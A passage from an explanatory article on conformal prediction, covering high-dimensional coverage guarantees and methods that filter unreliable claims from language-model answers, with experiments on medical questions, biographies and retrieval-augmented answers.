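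Ties can break the equivalence. With three observations and a 50% level, for example, removing the middle one leaves a median that could lie anywhere between the other two, so it is unclear whether the fit covers the removed value. When outcomes are continuous, adding a tiny amount of noise to the features or a tiny penalty resolves the ties. Gibbs and his co-authors did neither in their experiments, and the estimates were still accurate. They also proved that the estimates approach the true coverage as the number of observations grows, even if the number of features grows in proportion. The proof assumes a linear model with normally distributed features and fewer than about 64 features per 100 observations.

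They tested the corrections on the crime data, now with up to 99 features and 400 training communities. They also tested them on the number of times people shared news articles, with up to 55 features and 200 training articles. Ordinary quantile regression missed too often as features were added. The three corrections, the randomised 2023 method and conformalized quantile regression all reached 90% coverage. The level and additive adjustments gave the shortest intervals, and the 2023 method's intervals were up to twice as long as the level adjustment's.

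The ranking changes for coverage across different kinds of case. When Gibbs and his co-authors weighted cases by each feature in turn, the 2023 method and fixed dual thresholding had the lowest error. The level and additive adjustments did worse because their penalties introduce some bias, but they still beat ordinary and conformalized quantile regression. These two adjustments suit someone who needs short intervals and fast predictions. Fixed dual thresholding is better when even coverage matters more, because its coverage was about as even as the randomised method's and it gives the same answer every time.

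### Why the new case belongs in the fit

The trial score is a form of full conformal prediction, which includes the new case in the fit. The standard guarantee does not control training-conditional coverage, and a sufficiently contrived fitting procedure can push that coverage arbitrarily far from the target. If the fitted model instead stabilizes as data accumulate, one extra case hardly changes it, and the computationally demanding refitting seems pointless. *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions* (Gibbs and Candès, 2025) examined the situation in between, where ordinary models do not stabilize because the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations.

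Gibbs and Candès worked mainly with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. The model's error on a training case is approximately the error it would have made without seeing that case, multiplied by a factor below 1. If the factor is 0.8 for every case and the errors follow a bell curve, a nominal 90% interval based on training errors covers only about 81% of new cases. More data do not help if the number of features grows in proportion. Full conformal prediction includes the new case in the fit too, which shrinks its error in the same way and makes it comparable to the training errors. They proved that the training-conditional coverage of full conformal prediction converges to the target, while that of the uncorrected method converges to a lower value.

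In simulations with 200 observations, the bias appeared with as few as 10 or 20 features. The uncorrected intervals covered too little, while full conformal prediction stayed close to 90% coverage throughout. With 800 observations, coverage varied little from one training set to another. The proofs also apply to a family of smooth loss functions that are less sensitive to outliers than squared error. For quantile regression and the LASSO, a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, Gibbs and Candès offer only conjectures, which their simulations closely support. All of these results assume that the outcome is a linear function of the features plus independent noise.

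Conformal prediction normally requires treating the new case exactly like the training cases at every stage, including the choice of penalty. Gibbs and Candès proved that for these regressions the user can choose the strength of the penalty from the training data alone, provided that it stays above some fixed positive value. This reduces computation, because the trial outcome then has to enter only the regression, and the user searches for a good penalty once instead of once for every new case. In simulations with one feature for every four observations, choosing the penalty by cross-validation gave coverage that approached 90% about as quickly as fixing it in advance.

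## Error guarantees for the answers of language models

A house price lies either inside or outside a predicted interval, but a paragraph about a medicine has no obvious equivalent of an interval. One option is to generate several answers and guarantee that at least one is right, but the reader must then work out which. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Mohri and Hashimoto proposed keeping a single answer and deleting its doubtful parts. This is similar to widening an interval, because a biography that gives only a person's profession is consistent with more possible facts than one that also gives a birthplace.

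### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write an answer, split it into separate claims and rate its confidence in each claim. Their most effective rating method was to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contained the claim. An invented birth date is more likely than a well-known one to change from one answer to the next.

Suppose an answer has five claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the third is false. The threshold must be above 0.6 to remove that claim, so the method also deletes two of the four true claims, those scored 0.4 and 0.2.

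Calibration requires past answers whose claims someone has marked as true or false. The conformity score of each answer is the highest confidence given to any of its false claims, which is 0.6 in the example. With 99 such answers and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest conformity score, as in split conformal prediction. If the threshold is 0.75, the method deletes every claim with confidence 0.75 or less from a new answer. By the usual ranking argument, the chance that no false claim remains is at least 90%.

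Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three data sets by hand. Filtering raised the share of biographies without false claims from about a quarter to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of correct answers by 15 percentage points, and on maths problems, deleting a tenth raised it by about as much. With only 25 answers for calibration, however, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine points across random splits.

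### Uneven reliability and lost text

Cherian and colleagues identified two faults in this method. The guarantee is marginal, so answers on some topics can be much less reliable than the stated 90%. The confidence scores are also only weakly related to whether claims are true, so a threshold strict enough to catch the false claims also removes a lot of accurate text.

They demonstrated the first fault on short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages, using page views in January 2023 to measure how well known each person was. With a single threshold, filtered answers about obscure people were much less reliable than those about well-known people. The 2023 method for chosen groups corrected this by making the threshold depend on the number of views. Coverage was then accurate at every level of popularity, but the filter kept fewer claims about obscure people, which made the second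 fault worse for them.

### Learning a better confidence score

*Conditional boosting* improves the scores so that the filter removes less text. In the medical experiment described below, Cherian and colleagues combined four scores: how often a claim recurred in repeated answers, the model's own estimate of the claim's probability, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model gave to the letter T when asked to reply T or F. They then looked for the weights that let the filter keep the most claims.

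The search adjusts the weights in small steps, each in the direction that increases the number of claims kept. This direction is hard to calculate for two reasons. The number of claims kept changes in jumps, so Cherian and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation. The threshold also changes with the weights, because it comes from a quantile regression on scores that depend on them.

They dealt with the moving threshold by using the fact that a quantile regression passes exactly through some of the calibration scores. A very small change in the weights normally leaves it passing through the same answers' scores, so the threshold changes with those scores. In the simplest case, the threshold is a constant equal to one answer's score. If a small change in a weight raises that score by 0.002, the threshold also rises by 0.002. With more features, the threshold changes by a weighted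 sum of the changes in several scores.

An earlier algorithm by David Stutz and colleagues tuned scores in a similar way but required only marginal coverage. In a simulation, it produced some shorter intervals, but coverage was extremely poor where outcomes varied most. Conditional boosting kept coverage close to the target in that region. It also searches for good weights on data separate from the final calibration data, so the search doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

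### Letting the stated probability vary

Cherian wrote in the abstract of a 2025 talk that the guarantees of methods that make few assumptions are often "misaligned with practitioners' needs". A 90% guarantee on a nearly empty answer is an example. *Level-adaptive conformal prediction* instead keeps most of the answer and lowers the stated probability when the question is hard.

1. On separate data, run the filter at many error rates and record the smallest rate at which each answer keeps at least 70% of its claims.
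2. Fit a quantile regression that predicts this rate from features such as the length of the question and the average confidence score.
3. Use the prediction as the new answer's error rate, within limits. In the medical experiment these were 10% and 50%, so the stated probability was always between 50% and 90%.
4. Calibrate the threshold with each past answer's own error rate in the pinball loss.

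These steps alone don't make the stated probabilities trustworthy. If the threshold function is constant, the theory guarantees only that they are right on average over all answers. In a simulation of this case, the true coverage was unrelated to the stated probability. Cherian and colleagues therefore added groups defined by the stated probability, such as all answers with one between 60% and 65%. The conditional method then calibrates the probabilities by making their average in each group match the share of answers without false claims.

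### The medical and biography experiments

For the main test, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered health questions from four collections, and GPT-4o split the answers into claims. Cherian and colleagues used 2,354 answers for calibration and 500 for testing in each of 100 random splits. At a fixed 90% level, the learned score kept 39% of the claims on average, a substantial improvement over the 24% kept by the recurrence score alone, though the filter still deleted most of the claims.

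When the adaptive method was set to keep 70% of the claims, most answers met that goal. The stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and were close to the observed frequencies. One question was how often a shingles vaccine is required. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer was that adults aged 50 and older should have two doses, two to six months apart, and receive the vaccine once in their lifetime. Mohri and Hashimoto's method at 90% removed nearly the whole answer, while the adaptive method kept nearly all of it, with a stated probability of 63%.

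The confidence scores were less informative for the biographies, so Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer and aimed to keep 80% of the text. The stated probabilities were again well calibrated. If they had allowed no false claims, the stated probability would rarely have exceeded 50%.

These figures show how much the two remedies improved the filter on the same answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, so they are a poor guide to how much text the filter would keep from a current model.

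### What a 63% assurance is worth

Of 100 answers with a stated probability of 63%, about 37 contain at least one false claim. The reader cannot tell which ones, so someone deciding when to have a second vaccine dose would still have to check the answer. The share of claims that are false can be much lower than 37%, since ten independent claims that are each 95.5% likely to be true have a 63% chance of all being true. Stated probabilities are likely to be more useful to an organisation that handles many answers and can send the least reliable ones to an expert.

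In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that variable error rates are unsuitable for high-stakes uses, which need a fixed guarantee. Their method, MACI, ranks claims by estimated probability and adds them in order as long as the product of their probabilities stays at or above a threshold. For claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.8, the product falls from 0.99 to 0.94 to 0.75, so with a threshold of 0.9, MACI keeps the first two.

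On the medical questions, with the guarantee fixed at 90%, MACI kept 50% of the claims, compared with 31% for the method of Cherian and colleagues and 2% for Mohri and Hashimoto's. MACI pools the ratings of three language models, so better scores may explain much of its advantage. On biographies, Noh and colleagues set the adaptive method to keep about as much text as MACI, roughly a quarter. The adaptive method's answers were free of false claims 72% of the time, compared with 90% for MACI's. A calibrated 72% is still accurate, but a hospital that requires 90% could not use it. The tests used answers mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so they don't show how the filters perform on newer models.

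### Familiar questions and correct labels

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, list two assumptions behind the guarantee: new questions and answers are exchangeable with those used for calibration, and the labels on the calibration claims are correct.

The first assumption fails when users start asking different questions, as Cherian and colleagues acknowledge. Noh and colleagues tested this by calibrating MACI on easier medical questions and applying it to harder ones. With an 80% target, coverage in three groups of answers fell to between 65% and 77%. Coverage was between 75% and 84% after they resampled the calibration answers to resemble the new ones, an idea from the 2019 covariate-shift method of Tibshirani and colleagues. This correction requires some knowledge of the new questions.

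Replacing the language model can break the assumption too. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calibrated filters on GPT-4's claims and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Reliability sometimes fell below the target, most clearly on maths problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set restored reliability but left many more answers empty.

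Errors in the labels are a less visible weakness. Mohri and Hashimoto checked their claims by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Checking by hand is feasible for 150 answers but very expensive for thousands, so in the medical experiment GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim according to whether a reference answer supported it. Some of the reference answers also came from a language model. A true claim may be labeled false if the reference omits it, and a false claim is labeled true if the reference contains the same mistake. If 5% of the answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo labels as free of false claims actually contain one, a nominal 90% guarantee falls to 85.5%.

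### Empty answers from a newer model

In October 2026, Rehman and Yeh published a test on GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026). The model searched Wikipedia passages before answering and could decide to search again. The filter then scored each claim by its similarity to the passages found. The usual measure of success counts an empty answer as correct, since it contains no false claim. Rehman and Yeh also reported how many answers were empty, which makes it possible to separate the outcomes. For every 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the results were approximately as follows:

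| Target | Every remaining claim supported | At least one unsupported claim | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| 80% | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 |

The 80% target looks like a good choice, because it halves the number of answers with an unsupported claim and loses only three fully supported ones. At 90%, the filter meets its target mostly by returning nothing for half of the questions. Only 84.5% of the remaining answers are fully supported, so a reader who assumes that a non-empty answer is 90% reliable is mistaken, even though the guarantee holds.

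The results were better on two other sets of questions, where 74% and 80% of answers were non-empty at the 90% target. Each set had only 60 questions, 30 of them used for calibration. GPT-6 Luna also judged its own claims. Similarity to a passage is a crude test of truth, since a false sentence can closely resemble a true one. A better score would probably leave fewer answers empty. Chen and colleagues found that small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim did at least as well as general language models asked for a confidence score, and used less than a hundredth of the computation.

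### What deletion cannot repair

A filter cannot add anything to an answer. A reply about a medicine can contain only true claims and still cause harm if it omits a dangerous interaction. The filter can also create such an omission by removing a true warning that received a low score while keeping the recommendation it qualified.

Deleting one step in a chain of reasoning can leave the next without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore maps how the steps depend on each other and filters them together. The method reached 90% factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims.

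A language model that rewrites the surviving claims as readable prose may introduce new errors. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids deleting claims by calibrating how the model samples its answers, so that it is more likely to produce a complete and reliable one. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that describe images, relaxes the target by limiting the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. With a 5% limit, every answer could contain one false claim in twenty, which may be acceptable for a photo caption but not for a prescription.

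### Gibbs's public statements on AI

The 2024 paper with Cherian and Candès is the closest Gibbs has come to a public position on AI safety. They describe invented facts and toxic text as a "misalignment" between user goals and model behavior, and argue that this hinders the use of language models where AI help seems most promising, such as in legal work and customer service.

They also extended the filter to other kinds of harm, including toxic or discriminatory content. The user chooses a measure of harm and a limit, and the method keeps the harm below that limit with the stated probability. The theory requires that an empty answer does no harm and that deleting a claim never increases the harm. The second condition is doubtful for toxicity, since an answer that quotes a slur becomes worse if the filter deletes the sentence condemning it. The paper's experiments on language models cover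 only factual errors.

In the abstract of a talk at Georgia Tech, Gibbs presented filtering false information as one application of his work on conditional guarantees, alongside prediction sets for ordinary regression models. According to his homepage, his research aims to quantify and communicate the uncertainty of predictions from black-box models. Web and news searches found no public statement by him on AI risk or governance.
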